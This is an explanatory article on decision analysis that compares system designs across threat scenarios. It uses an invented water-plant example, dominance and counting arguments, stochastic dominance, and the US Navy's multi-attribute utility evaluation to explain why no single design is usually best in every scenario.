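# Comparing designs across threat scenarios: why none is best in all of them, and how expected utilities are combined

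## What does it mean to compare designs across scenarios?

Comparing designs across threat scenarios is a standard problem in decision analysis, the branch of decision theory that deals with practical choices. An organisation can build only one of several proposed systems, and doesn't know which of several threats the system may face. A water company, for example, may have three plans for protecting a treatment plant against flood, break-in and cyberattack, and the plan that works best against a flood may work poorly against a cyberattack. Analysts estimate how well each plan would do in each scenario, then average the estimates, weighting each by how probable its scenario is.

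In *Handbook for Decision Analysis*, Barclay, Brown and Kelly (1977) use military radios to illustrate the problem. One radio may be lighter and more reliable than another but have less range and fewer channels, and soldiers may need a radio in a city or in open desert. They ask, "Which would be the best design for all?" They break every decision into four elements: the available courses of action, the possible consequences of each, the value of each consequence, and its likelihood.

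### Designs, scenarios and outcomes

A design is one of the proposed systems being compared, with fixed characteristics. If the water company adds a metre to a flood wall, it has a different design. A scenario is a description of the circumstances, including any threat, in which the design would have to perform. Pace (1986), in *Use of Scenarios in Technical Evaluations*, defines it as a statement of assumptions about the environment in which a particular system operates. He objects to analysts who include parts of the system in the scenario, because if engineers increase a radar's power and its detection range grows, they need to know that the gain came from the radar and not from an easier test. The environment in Pace's sense includes weather, terrain and the enemy. It may also cover a range of conditions, such as sea states from 0 to 7, so a single "flood" scenario can cover floods of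 various depths.

The scenarios in a comparison are mutually exclusive and cover every case being considered, so exactly one of them occurs. If intruders might break in and disable the control software on the same night, the company needs a separate scenario for both happening together. Decision theorists usually write "acts" and "states" where an engineer would write "designs" and "scenarios". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, states are things outside the decision-maker's control that influence the decision's outcome.

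An outcome is what results from a design in a given scenario: the supply continues without a break, the town loses water for two days, or contaminated water reaches the mains. Each pairing of design and scenario usually has several possible outcomes, each with its own probability, because the same wall may hold in one flood and give way in another. The simplest versions of the theory instead assume that the act (here, the design) and the state (the scenario) together determine a single outcome.

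### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, scaled so that averages over uncertain outcomes are meaningful. Ranking the outcomes is not enough for this, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, while leaving it gives an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The choice depends on the distances between the utilities, so there must be some basis for setting them.

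Utilities come from choices between gambles. Barclay and colleagues give the example of a contractor who could lose as much as $20,000, which they assign a utility of 0, or gain as much as $50,000, which they assign a utility of 100. An analyst asks him what certain sum would be as good as a 66 per cent chance of the gain and a 34 per cent chance of the loss. He answers $0, so $0 has a utility of 66. The gamble is worth $26,200 on average, so he dislikes risk a good deal. The utility scale now includes that dislike, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for it later.

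For the water plant, let 0 stand for the worst outcome considered and 100 for the best. An outcome has utility 70 if the company finds it exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. The end points are a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not affect any comparison. But the company cannot use a separate scale for each threat. If 100 meant the best outcome that can be hoped for in a flood in one column and in a cyberattack in the next, an average of the two would have no meaning.

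Besides sharing a common scale, the scores need to take uncertainty into account. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundations of Decision Analysis* (1986) separates value functions, which record how strongly an evaluator prefers one known result to another, from utility functions, which also account for uncertainty. Every utility function is a value function, but a value function need not be a utility function. If a panel of engineers rates results from 0 to 100 without considering gambles, the ratings are values, and weighting them by probabilities may misrepresent what the engineers would choose.

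Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability:

expected utility = (probability of outcome 1 × its utility) + (probability of outcome 2 × its utility) + …

Comparing designs involves averaging utility at two levels. A design's per-scenario expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes if that scenario occurs, weighted by their probabilities. If a design has a 0.9 chance of keeping a flood out completely (utility 100) and a 0.1 chance of failing completely (utility 0), its expected utility in the flood scenario is 90. The design's overall expected utility is the average of its per-scenario expected utilities, weighted by the probability of each scenario.

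### What entitles anyone to average utilities

It is not obvious that a sensible person has to judge a risky option by an average. One familiar argument for doing so is that over many independent repetitions of the same gamble, the average result is very likely to come close to the expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the weaknesses of this argument. The most damaging one here is that many decisions, such as a company's decision to build a single plant, are not repeated.

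Barclay and colleagues have a better argument, which works for a single choice. Gamble A pays $7,000 on heads and nothing on tails. Gamble B pays $4,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails. For a cautious person, the utilities of $7,000, $4,000, $1,000 and nothing might be 100, 84, 50 and 0, so A has an expected utility of 50 and B has 67. These utilities mean that the person considers $4,000 as good as an 84 per cent chance of $7,000, and $1,000 as good as a 50 per cent chance of $7,000. If those chances replace the prizes, B becomes a 67 per cent chance of $7,000 and otherwise nothing. Anyone would prefer that to A, which is a 50 per cent chance of the same prize. On this reading, an option's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in a simple gamble that the person regards as equivalent.

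The argument depends on the assumption that swapping one thing for another equally good thing leaves a preference intact. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned assumptions of this sort into axioms in 1944, for lotteries with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four of them:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
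- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this remains so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third thing.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

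Outside games of chance, probabilities are rarely known. Economists call a choice one of "risk" when the decision-maker knows the probabilities or, as Stefánsson puts it in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, at least deems it suitable to act as if she did. They call it "uncertainty" when she has to rely on her own beliefs. Leonard Savage's 1954 account of uncertainty starts with preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world, and derives the probabilities from those preferences. Someone who would rather bet on a flood than on a cyberattack for the same prize evidently thinks the flood more likely. Savage proved that if preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities, together with a utility function, represents them as maximising expected utility. Under his best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence,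 a choice between two acts should not depend on the states in which both have the same outcome. If two designs would fare identically in a cyberattack, how badly they would fare in it should not affect the choice between them.

People do break these axioms, and not always foolishly. The economist Maurice Allais found the classic case in the early 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 100 tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. If the 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble for $2,500. The switch violates independence because only tickets that paid the same under both options changed, and no assignment of utilities can reproduce it. A water company that attaches special importance to a guaranteed minimum may well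 have preferences like these, and averaging would then get them wrong.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, raises a more general doubt. He regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a real decision to a gambler's decision in a game of pure chance and may or may not be convincing. The analogy is probably fairly good for floods, which have long records, and weaker for a hacker's intentions. This does not make averaging arbitrary, but the axioms justify it only for evaluators who accept them on reflection.

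### Three designs for a water plant

The example used from here on is invented. A company has three designs for protecting a water plant, and its analysts have scored each design in each threat scenario on a single scale from 0 to 100. Each score is the design's expected utility in that scenario.

| | Flood | Break-in | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Design 1 | 90 | 40 | 25 |
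| Design 2 | 50 | 70 | 85 |
| Design 3 | 70 | 65 | 60 |

The probabilities sum to one because the comparison assumes that exactly one of these three scenarios happens. There is no column for a year without an incident. Adding one in which all three designs scored the same would narrow the gaps between their overall figures but not change their order.

### Three senses of "best"

In the strongest sense, a design is the best if no other design scores higher in any scenario. No design for the water plant meets this standard, because Design 1 scores highest in a flood, while Design 2 scores highest in a break-in and in a cyberattack.

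Dominance is a weaker claim than being best in every scenario, since it compares only two designs. One design dominates another if it is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. We can check this by comparing the two designs' rows, without using probabilities. Design 1 beats Design 2 in a flood (90 to 50) but loses in a break-in (40 to 70). It also beats Design 3 in a flood (90 to 70) but loses in a break-in (40 to 65). Design 2 beats Design 3 in a break-in (70 to 65) and a cyberattack (85 to 60) but loses in a flood (50 to 70). In every pair, each design loses to the other in at least one scenario, so none dominates another and all three are non-dominated.

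Suppose a contractor offers a Design 4 that scores 65, 60 and 60. Design 3 dominates it, scoring higher in a flood and a break-in and the same in a cyberattack. The company can therefore drop Design 4 even if its managers disagree about how likely each scenario is. But Design 3 is still not the best in any scenario, and dominating Design 4 does not strengthen the case for choosing Design 3 over Designs 1 and 2.

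The remaining meaning is that a design has the highest overall expected utility, which depends on the scenario probabilities as well as the scores. With the probabilities in the table, Design 3 has the highest overall expected utility, although it isn't the best in any scenario and dominates neither of the designs it was originally compared with. If a flood were nearly certain, Design 1 would have the highest instead.

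A design that is best in every scenario has an overall expected utility at least as high as any rival's, whatever the probabilities, because every term in its average is at least as large. For the same reason, a design that dominates a rival cannot have a lower overall expected utility than that rival, though a third design may beat them both. But a design with a higher overall expected utility than its rivals may still do worse than one of them in some scenarios. Design 3 has the highest overall expected utility, for example, but in a cyberattack it falls 25 points short of Design 2, a gap that decision theorists call regret.

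Even a design that dominates another can do worse in a particular event, because the scores are averages and its flood wall may happen to fail. Dominance also guarantees a higher overall figure only if the scenario probabilities stay the same whichever design the company builds. When the probabilities depend on the choice, an act that is better in every state can have the lower expected utility on one standard definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a puzzle about a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. Building a better fence does not change the chance of a flood, but an intruder who sees the fence may decide to attack the control software instead.

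## Why is one design rarely the best in every scenario?

None of the three designs for the water plant is best in every scenario, which is usual when evaluators compare serious proposals. Designers have limited resources to divide among the threats, and some features that help in one scenario do harm in another. Evaluators also tend to discard the designs that are worse in every scenario before the detailed comparison begins. In *Guidance for Decision*, Schwarz, Bowen and colleagues (1981) warn that analysing each contingency separately may produce a different ranking of the alternatives each time. One design is occasionally best in every scenario, so a view they describe as once held in the US military is too strong. It was that any attempt to find a unique best solution to a problem with many uncertain factors is "doomed to failure".

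### Limited money, weight and power

Suppose two designs for the water plant each use all of the same budget. If protection against each threat depends only on the money spent on it, and both contractors give equal value for money, then the design with the better flood wall must have weaker fences or weaker control software. Being better in every scenario would require spending more on every protection, which the budget rules out. The weakness matters more if an attacker looks for it.

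Weight, like money, can force designers to trade performance in one scenario for performance in another. Radar cannot detect targets below the horizon, so a higher antenna gives a warship's crew earlier warning of a missile flying just above the waves. In normal atmospheric conditions, the detection limit in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. Against a missile flying at 4 metres, raising the antenna from 16 to 25 metres extends the limit from about 25 to 29 kilometres. If the missile travels at 300 metres per second, the crew gains about 14 seconds. But placing a heavy antenna higher also raises the ship's centre of gravity, which makes the ship more likely to capsize if a torpedo floods part of the hull. The designers can widen the hull to restore stability, but this costs money and usually makes the ship slower. Electrical power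 is also limited, and the crew cannot use the same power to jam an enemy's radar and run the ship's own.

One design can still dominate the others under a fixed budget. Some purchases help against several threats. A backup generator, for example, keeps the pumps running whether a flood or an intruder has cut off the mains supply. One contractor may also be more efficient than another. Quade (1981), in *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives*, describes a case from the Greater New York Blood Program. Most areas of the United States kept large stocks in hospital blood banks to prevent shortages, and about a fifth of the donated blood went out of date. Very small stocks would have wasted little blood but risked running out. The programme's analysts proposed scheduled deliveries, with extra ones when a hospital ran short. In the first test, waste fell from 20 to 4 per cent and weekly deliveries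 to each hospital fell from 7.8 to 4.2, while blood remained as available as before.

The old arrangement was inefficient enough that the new one could improve on it in several respects at once. The analysts' models then suggested that about 4 per cent was the lowest achievable rate of waste when balanced against availability and delivery costs. A fixed budget therefore forces designers to choose between threats only once they have removed most of the waste, which competent designers have usually done by the time they submit a proposal.

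### Features that help in one scenario and hurt in another

Some conflicts would remain even if money were unlimited. A remote connection would let engineers run the water plant's pumps from another site, so the company could evacuate the plant in a flood without interrupting the supply. But it would also give hackers a route to the pumps. The company can pay for better passwords and monitoring, but a plant with no outside connection would still be harder to attack. Similarly, an electric door lock that stays shut when the power fails keeps intruders out during a blackout but may trap staff in a fire, while one that opens lets staff escape but may let intruders in.

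Different stages of a single task may place conflicting demands on a design. Ferris and Barker, in *System Scenario Selection Method for Faster Analysis*, divide the job of carrying supplies from a ship to a base on land into steps such as loading, closing the vehicle, travelling and unloading. They point out that the most difficult condition for one step may not be the most difficult for another. For example, a flat-bottomed craft can run up a beach to unload but rides badly in rough open water. They also note that people use systems for purposes the designers never had in mind, simply because the systems are available.

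Schwarz and colleagues recount a study of a forest in New Brunswick, Canada, that shows how hard it can be to remove a conflict by redesign. The forest had an insect pest, the budworm, and analysts used a computer model to compare ways of managing it. New rules for spraying and harvesting improved timber volume, industry profits and the forest's value for recreation, but somewhat worsened employment and required more insecticide. The analysts then tried cutting down threatened trees, which reduced spraying but made employment more irregular. Finally, they added a hypothetical virus that attacks the budworm. Spraying fell substantially without a large rise in unemployment, and the forest had more timber than under any other policy, but the tree-cutting policy was still better for recreation. The study compared policies across effects rather than threats, but an analyst looks for dominance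 in the same way, by comparing two policies on each effect in turn. The virus policy came closer to being best on every effect than any rearrangement of spraying and felling had, because it used a new technology.

### What early screening leaves

Evaluators seldom analyse every proposal in detail. Quade recommends generating many alternatives and then cutting them to about ten or fewer, partly by removing those that others dominate or almost dominate. In an MIT lecture on evaluating designs, de Neufville also advises engineers to discard dominated solutions first, whether they start with ten or a thousand.

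After this screening, each remaining design beats every other remaining design in at least one scenario, unless two have identical scores. With only two scenarios, such as a flood and a cyberattack, and no ties, the ranking of the remaining designs in one scenario is the exact reverse of their ranking in the other. Otherwise, one design would beat another in both scenarios, and the screening would have removed the weaker one. Screening can therefore produce a strong conflict between scenarios even when there was no strong conflict among the original proposals.

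A design that was best in every scenario would dominate all the others, so it would be the only one left after screening. Quade similarly says that an outstandingly good alternative may make further analysis unnecessary. The comparisons that reach detailed evaluation are therefore mostly those in which no such design appeared, which makes evaluators' experience a biased guide to how often one design is best in every scenario.

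Removing a design that is only "almost" dominated risks discarding the best one. Such a design may be slightly worse in three scenarios but much better in the fourth, and if the fourth is probable, it may have the highest overall expected utility. Removing a truly dominated design does not carry this risk as long as the scenario probabilities do not depend on the choice of design.

### The counting argument

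A simple calculation shows how quickly the chance of a universal winner falls as scenarios are added. Suppose there are six designs and four scenarios, each design is equally likely to be the best in any scenario, and the result in one scenario has no bearing on the results in the others. A particular design then has a 1/6 chance of being best in each scenario, and a chance of (1/6)^4 = 1/1,296 of being best in all four. Two designs cannot both win all four, so the chances for the six designs can be added:

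6 × (1/6)^4 = 1/216

This is slightly less than half of one per cent. For m designs and n scenarios, the chance is 1/m^(n−1).

Being non-dominated is a much easier test, and many designs pass it. Let A(m, n) be the expected number of non-dominated designs among m designs in n scenarios. Assume that scores are independent across designs and scenarios, that all designs' scores within a scenario have the same distribution, and that this distribution is continuous, so ties have zero probability. Then A(m, 1) = 1, because only the top scorer is non-dominated when there is one scenario, and A(1, n) = 1, because a single design has no other design to dominate it.

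For the other cases, consider the design that scores lowest in the last scenario. It cannot dominate any of the other m − 1 designs, since all of them beat it there. Whether any of those is dominated therefore depends only on how they compare with one another, and on average A(m − 1, n) of them are non-dominated. The lowest scorer has already lost to every rival in the last scenario, so it is non-dominated only if no rival beats it in all of the other n − 1 scenarios. Its low score in the last scenario carries no information about its scores elsewhere. It therefore has the same chance as any other design of being non-dominated in those n − 1 scenarios, which is A(m, n − 1)/m. Adding the two parts gives

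A(m, n) = A(m − 1, n) + A(m, n − 1)/m

For two scenarios and m designs, this equals 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.45 for six designs. The same calculation for more scenarios gives the figures below.

| Independent scenarios | Chance that one of six designs is best in all | Expected number of non-dominated designs out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 3.75 |
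| 4 | 1/216 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 1/1,296 | 5.26 |

With four scenarios, about 4.7 of the six designs are non-dominated on average. Evaluators can therefore expect to eliminate one or two designs without using probabilities, but they can almost never narrow the six down to one.

Statisticians were studying this count by 1966. Calpine and Golding (1976), in *Some properties of pareto-optimal choices in decision problems*, estimated it for candidates compared on several qualities ("Pareto-optimal" means non-dominated). Computer scientists commonly cite *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors*, by Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978). A vector here is a row of numbers, such as a design's scores, and a maximum is a row that no other row dominates. Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz (2005), in *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets*, explain that a program searching a database for non-dominated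 rows has much less work to do if there are few of them. They credit Bentley and colleagues with showing that, for m rows and a fixed number n of columns, the average grows no faster than (ln m)^(n−1) (ln is the natural logarithm).

The number of non-dominated designs grows slowly as designs are added. Among a million designs with independent scores in four scenarios, only about 500 would be non-dominated. For large collections, Godfrey and colleagues approximate the number as (ln m + 0.577)^(n−1) divided by (n−1)!, where m is the number of designs and n the number of scenarios. This approximation is unsuitable for a shortlist. With six designs and four scenarios it gives 2.2, while the exact value is 4.7, so an evaluator should use the exact recursion.

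Adding scenarios makes it less likely that any design dominates another, meaning beats it in every scenario, while adding designs makes it more likely. If the scenarios are independent, one design beats another in all n of them with probability 1/2^n. Among m designs, there are m(m − 1) ways to choose which might beat which, so the chance that any design dominates another is at most m(m − 1)/2^n. For six designs and ten scenarios, this is 30/1,024, or less than 3 per cent. In *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove that, for large m, dominance practically disappears at about 2.9 × ln m scenarios, where on average about one design is still dominated. With a thousand designs, this is about 20 scenarios.

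### When dominance is more likely

The main weakness of the counting argument is that real scores are not independent. A contractor with good engineers will probably build a better wall, a better fence and better software than a careless one. Suppose that one of the six contractors has an 80 per cent chance of producing the best design in each scenario, but the company does not know which one. To the company, each design is still equally likely to be the best in any given scenario, but the chance that one design wins all four is now about 0.8^4 = 0.41, instead of 1/216. The good contractor would need about an 84 per cent chance in each scenario to have an even chance of winning all four.

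Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, measured how the correlation between objectives affects the number of non-dominated solutions in artificial problems. Each problem had 18 yes-or-no choices, giving 262,144 possible solutions, and two, three or five objectives. They set the correlation in advance and averaged the results over 30 random problems for each setting. With five objectives and a slight negative correlation of −0.2, about a tenth of the solutions were non-dominated, or roughly 26,000. With a correlation of 0.9, the share was about one in 10,000, or roughly 26 solutions. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) also reports experiments in which the count fell as the correlation rose. The objectives in these problems correspond to the scenarios in a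 comparison of designs, so the direction of the effect should carry over. The size of the effect should not, because a shortlist of six proposals is very different from a complete list of 262,144 solutions.

Correlation can also be negative, and a fixed budget tends to make it so. In the extreme case, every design has the same total score across the scenarios, so a gain in one scenario is exactly offset by losses in others and all six designs are non-dominated. At the other extreme, every scenario ranks the designs in the same order, and only one is non-dominated. The figure of 4.7 lies between these cases, and an evaluator should treat it as a benchmark, not a forecast. The more scenarios there are, the less strongly they can all conflict with one another. Verel and colleagues note that if all pairs of M objectives have the same correlation, it cannot be lower than −1/(M − 1), which is −0.5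 for three objectives and −0.25 for five. For example, if protection against break-ins strongly conflicts with both flood protection and protection against hackers, the latter two will tend to go together.

A design with a much larger budget is also more likely to dominate the others. Suppose the water company considered a Design 5 that cost twice as much as the others. Design 5 could have the flood wall of Design 1 and the fences and software of Design 2. If these features did not interfere with one another, it might score 90, 70 and 85 and dominate all three original designs. That would not show that its engineers were better, or that the extra protection was worth the money. When the buyer sets a cost ceiling, as the US Navy has done for ships, the comparison excludes such designs.

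Whether one design is best in every scenario also depends on how many scenarios there are and how much they differ. With two designs and two independent scenarios, there is an even chance that one design is better in both. With four scenarios, the chance that one is better in all of them falls to one in eight. But splitting a single flood into four of slightly different depths does not create four independent scenarios, since the design that does best at 2 metres will probably do best at 2.2 metres. Ferris and Barker observe that many of the scenarios in a full analysis have a lot in common. For a vehicle that carries various loads, the type of load may greatly affect loading and unloading but is unlikely to affect the driver's controls. A list of 30 scenarios may therefore be equivalent to only a handful of independent ones.

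Coarse scoring similarly makes it more likely that one design dominates another. Godfrey and colleagues note that the expected number of non-dominated rows falls when many values are repeated. Suppose evaluators give two designs only a pass or a fail in each of four scenarios, with an even chance of each and all results independent. The chance that Design A does at least as well as Design B in every scenario is (3/4)^4 = 81/256. In 16 of those 81 cases the two have identical results, which leaves a 65/256 chance that A dominates B. B is just as likely to dominate A, so the chance that one dominates the other is 130/256, or about 51 per cent, compared with one in eight for continuous scores. Much of this increase comes from rounding, because the design that appears to lose may have been ahead in a scenario that both passed. Before eliminating a design, evaluators should check whether a finer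 scale would break the ties.

### First-order stochastic dominance

People may be able to rank two designs without agreeing on a utility for every outcome, even when neither design dominates the other. Suppose the only two scenarios are a flood and a cyberattack, and they are equally likely. Design A would keep 80 per cent of customers supplied with water in a flood and 40 per cent in a cyberattack. Design B would keep 30 per cent supplied in a flood and 70 per cent in a cyberattack. Each design does better in one scenario, so neither dominates. But A offers an even chance of 80 or 40 per cent, while B offers an even chance of 70 or 30 per cent, so anyone who wants more customers to have water should prefer A.

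Design A has first-order stochastic dominance over Design B if, for every level of performance, A is at least as likely as B to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. A then has at least as high an expected utility as B on every utility scale that gives better outcomes higher numbers. A cautious manager and a reckless one would therefore agree on A, although they might disagree about how much better it was.

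A design that is at least as good in every scenario, and better in one that could occur, also has stochastic dominance, but the water example shows that a design can have stochastic dominance without being at least as good in every scenario. De Neufville makes the point with cumulative curves, which plot the probability that a project will return no more than a given amount. If one design's curve is always to the right of another's, its returns are better overall, but he warns that it may do badly in the same conditions in which the other does well. In a gold mine, for example, the owners can dig in one direction or another, and the better choice depends on where the gold is. In the water example, a company that built A and then suffered a cyberattack would find that B could have kept another 30 per cent of its customers supplied. The company's regret has no weight in expected utility theory,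 because a design's expected utility depends only on its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Managers who expect to be blamed for a poor result may still take that regret into account.

Stochastic dominance also requires some knowledge of the scenario probabilities, which ordinary dominance does not. A stochastically dominates B only if a flood is at least as likely as a cyberattack. If the probability of a flood were 0.4, B would have a 0.6 chance of keeping 70 per cent of customers supplied and A only a 0.4 chance, and neither design would stochastically dominate the other. But the evaluators don't have to agree on the exact probability of a flood. If one thinks it is 0.55 and another thinks it is 0.9, they can still agree on A.

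Stochastic dominance often fails to identify a best design. Suppose, for simplicity, that the scores of the three original water-plant designs were certain outcomes and not averages. Design 3 never scores below 60 or above 70. Design 2 may score as low as 50 or as high as 85, and Design 1 as low as 25 or as high as 90. In each pair, one design has the better worst case and the other has the better best case, so neither stochastically dominates the other. The company then has to decide how much the good outcomes are worth compared with the bad ones, which a utility scale records.

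### The no-free-lunch theorems

Writers on design sometimes cite David Wolpert and William Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) to support the claim that nothing is best everywhere. The theorems concern search algorithms, which look for a good solution by testing one possibility after another. The best-known theorem covers algorithms that never test the same solution twice. It assumes a finite set of possible solutions, each with one of a finite number of values. If every possible assignment of values to solutions receives equal weight, all such algorithms perform equally well on average after any given number of tests, so none does better on average than picking untested solutions at random.

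A prospector has three sites, each of which may or may not contain ore, so there are eight possible maps. If all eight are equally likely, whichever site she drills first has ore on four of them. If she finds ore there, those four maps remain, and each of the other two sites has ore on two of them. This result gives her no reason to prefer either site, so no rule for choosing the next one can improve her chances. So if one rule does better than another on some maps, it must do worse on others, by the same amount in total.

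The theorems do not establish the trade-off between designs, although their result resembles it. They apply to search procedures, not to structures such as flood walls. They also depend on averaging over every possible assignment of values, most of which have no pattern. The scenarios for a water plant are a short list of physically plausible events, which do have patterns. For example, a wall that withstands 3 metres of water will normally withstand 2. Once some assignments are excluded, one algorithm can beat another on all the rest. If ore always lay at the first site and nowhere else, a prospector who started there would never do worse than one who started elsewhere.

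Designs can differ greatly in overall expected utility, and one may have no strengths that make up for its weaknesses. For example, a cracked flood wall is worse than a sound one in every flood, and it does not make the plant any safer from hackers.

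## How is a design scored within a single scenario?

The water plant's scores are invented, but real evaluators have to derive theirs from proposals for unbuilt systems. They commonly split a design's performance into small elements, rate each from 0 to 100, and combine the ratings into one score. Decision analysts call this method multi-attribute utility, where an attribute is any characteristic that affects how good the design is. Hays, O'Connor and Peterson (1975) describe in *An Application of Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* how the US Navy used it to compare six proposals for an electronic warfare system, which detects threats to a ship and responds to them, for example with decoys. Their firm, Decisions and Designs, helped the Navy build the model, so they were reporting on their own work.

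### The US Navy's electronic warfare evaluation

Under the US military's older purchasing policy, a service stated the performance it required and contractors designed systems to reach it. Taken literally, this made a system that responded in ten and a half minutes worthless if the requirement was ten. A 1971 Defense Department directive introduced a "design-to-cost" policy, which fixed a price ceiling and let performance vary. Contractors then competed to offer the most useful system for the same money. Their designs could be very different, so the Navy needed a method for comparing them.

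The Navy paid six contractors to prepare proposals. Each proposal covered five suites, or sets of equipment, for different classes of ship. The cost limits were $300,000, $500,000, $1 million, $2 million and $3 million per suite, with the cheapest intended for destroyer escorts and the $2 million suite for cruisers. The Navy's experts scored every suite in four scenarios, chosen from an original eight: a ship operating independently, operations in the open sea, resupply between moving ships, and an amphibious operation. Each proposal received 20 scores. The same technical performance could earn different scores in different scenarios, because a decoy might be far more effective in the open sea than in an amphibious operation.

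The Navy could have asked experts to rate each proposal as a whole, but Hays and colleagues argue that such ratings get worse as the information becomes more complex and varied. It could have relied on computer simulations, but these only predict what a system will do, and someone still has to judge how much that performance is worth. The Navy used simulation for narrowly technical questions and found that extending it would cost more than the evaluation's budget allowed.

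The 20 scores covered only technical performance, one of eight elements of what the Navy called military worth. Evaluators judged the other seven, as well as cost and management, without a detailed model.

### From predicted performance to effectiveness

The experts first broke the problem into factors. In the open-sea scenario, for example, a decoy's effectiveness depended on its probability of being available, its reaction time, its sensor, and its "effector", the part that acts on the threat. The sensor's effectiveness depended on how well it detected a threat, located it, identified the vehicle, and identified the source of the signals.

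They then needed a predicted level of performance for each of the smallest elements. The figures came from the contractors' proposals, and the Navy replaced any it considered unreasonable with its own estimates.

The next step was to convert each prediction into effectiveness, because 7 targets and 3 seconds cannot be averaged. For each measure of performance, the experts drew an effectiveness curve, a graph that assigns a score from 0 to 100 to each plausible level of performance. One curve covered the number of targets a sensor could handle before becoming saturated. The steeper the curve, the more effectiveness each improvement adds. If the curve is steep between 4 and 6 targets and almost flat above 8, a contractor gains little by raising a sensor's capacity from 8 to 10. Where a strict requirement really applies, the experts can draw a curve that jumps from 0 to 100 at the required level.

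### Three ways of combining elements

Suppose two elements have effectiveness A and B, each from 0 to 100, and X is their combined effectiveness. Hays and colleagues describe three rules for calculating X.

The additive rule is a weighted average, so a strength in one element can make up for a weakness in the other. If the elements are equally important, X = 0.5A + 0.5B. The rule is appropriate when the benefit of improving one element does not depend on the level of the other. In the Navy's model, better identification of vehicles made the sensor more effective by the same amount however well it identified signals.

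Under the multiplicative rule, X = A × B/100. If either element scores zero, the combination scores zero, however high the other scores.

The either-or rule combines two elements' scores, A and B, as X = 100 − (100 − A)(100 − B)/100. It suits elements that can each do the whole job. If both score 50, the first leaves half the job undone and the second does half of the rest, which gives 75. This rule played a negligible part in the Navy's model.

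| A | B | Additive, equal weights | Multiplicative | Either-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 80 | 40 | 60 | 32 | 88 |

A sensor shows why addition is sometimes wrong. Its ability to locate and identify a threat is useful only after it has detected the threat. If a sensor had perfect scores for location and both kinds of identification but could detect nothing, an additive rule with four equal weights would give it 75 out of 100, although it would be useless. The Navy therefore multiplied detection by a sum of the other elements. With every score written as a fraction from 0 to 1, the formula was

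sensor effectiveness = detection × (0.03 × location + 0.06 × vehicle identification + 0.21 × signal identification + 0.7)

The constant 0.7 means that a sensor with perfect detection keeps 70 per cent of its maximum effectiveness even if the other three elements score zero. The weights of those three add up to 0.3. Suppose a sensor scores 0.8 for detection, 0.5 for location, 1 for vehicle identification and 0.6 for signal identification. Its effectiveness is 0.8 × 0.901, or about 0.72. Raising detection to 0.9 would increase this to 0.81, while a perfect score for signal identification would increase it only to 0.79. A contractor could use this comparison to decide which improvement to make first.

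The three rules belong to one family, which Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978), in *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making*, take from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. For two elements it can be written as

X = aA + bB + (1 − a − b)AB/100

Here a is the fraction of full effectiveness that remains when A is at its best and B at its worst, and b is the fraction that remains in the opposite case. If a and b are both 0.5, the last term disappears and the rule is additive. If both are 0, only the product is left. If both are 1, the result is the either-or rule. Evaluators can choose a rule by asking how effective the system would be with one element at its best and the other at its worst. When a and b add up to less than 1, each element depends on the other, and when they add up to more than 1, each can partly replace the other.

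Multiplying scores can also mislead when zero marks only the bottom of an attribute's plausible range. If the plausible range for a sensor's capacity is 4 to 10 targets, an effectiveness curve may assign 0 to a capacity of 4. Multiplying would then make a sensor that can handle four targets count as worthless. Barclay and colleagues avoid this by converting an attribute's scale from 0–1 to 0.3–1 before multiplying if its worst level still leaves a system 30 per cent effective. A score of 0.5 then becomes 0.65.

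### Why weights depend on the range on offer

An additive rule needs weights, and people often set them by asking how important each attribute is in general. Hays and colleagues warn that this gives too much weight to attributes on which the proposals barely differ. Their experts instead considered how much overall value would increase if one attribute rose from the bottom of its range to the top. If such a rise adds 20 points for one attribute and 5 points for each of two others, the weights are 20/30, 5/30 and 5/30, or about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

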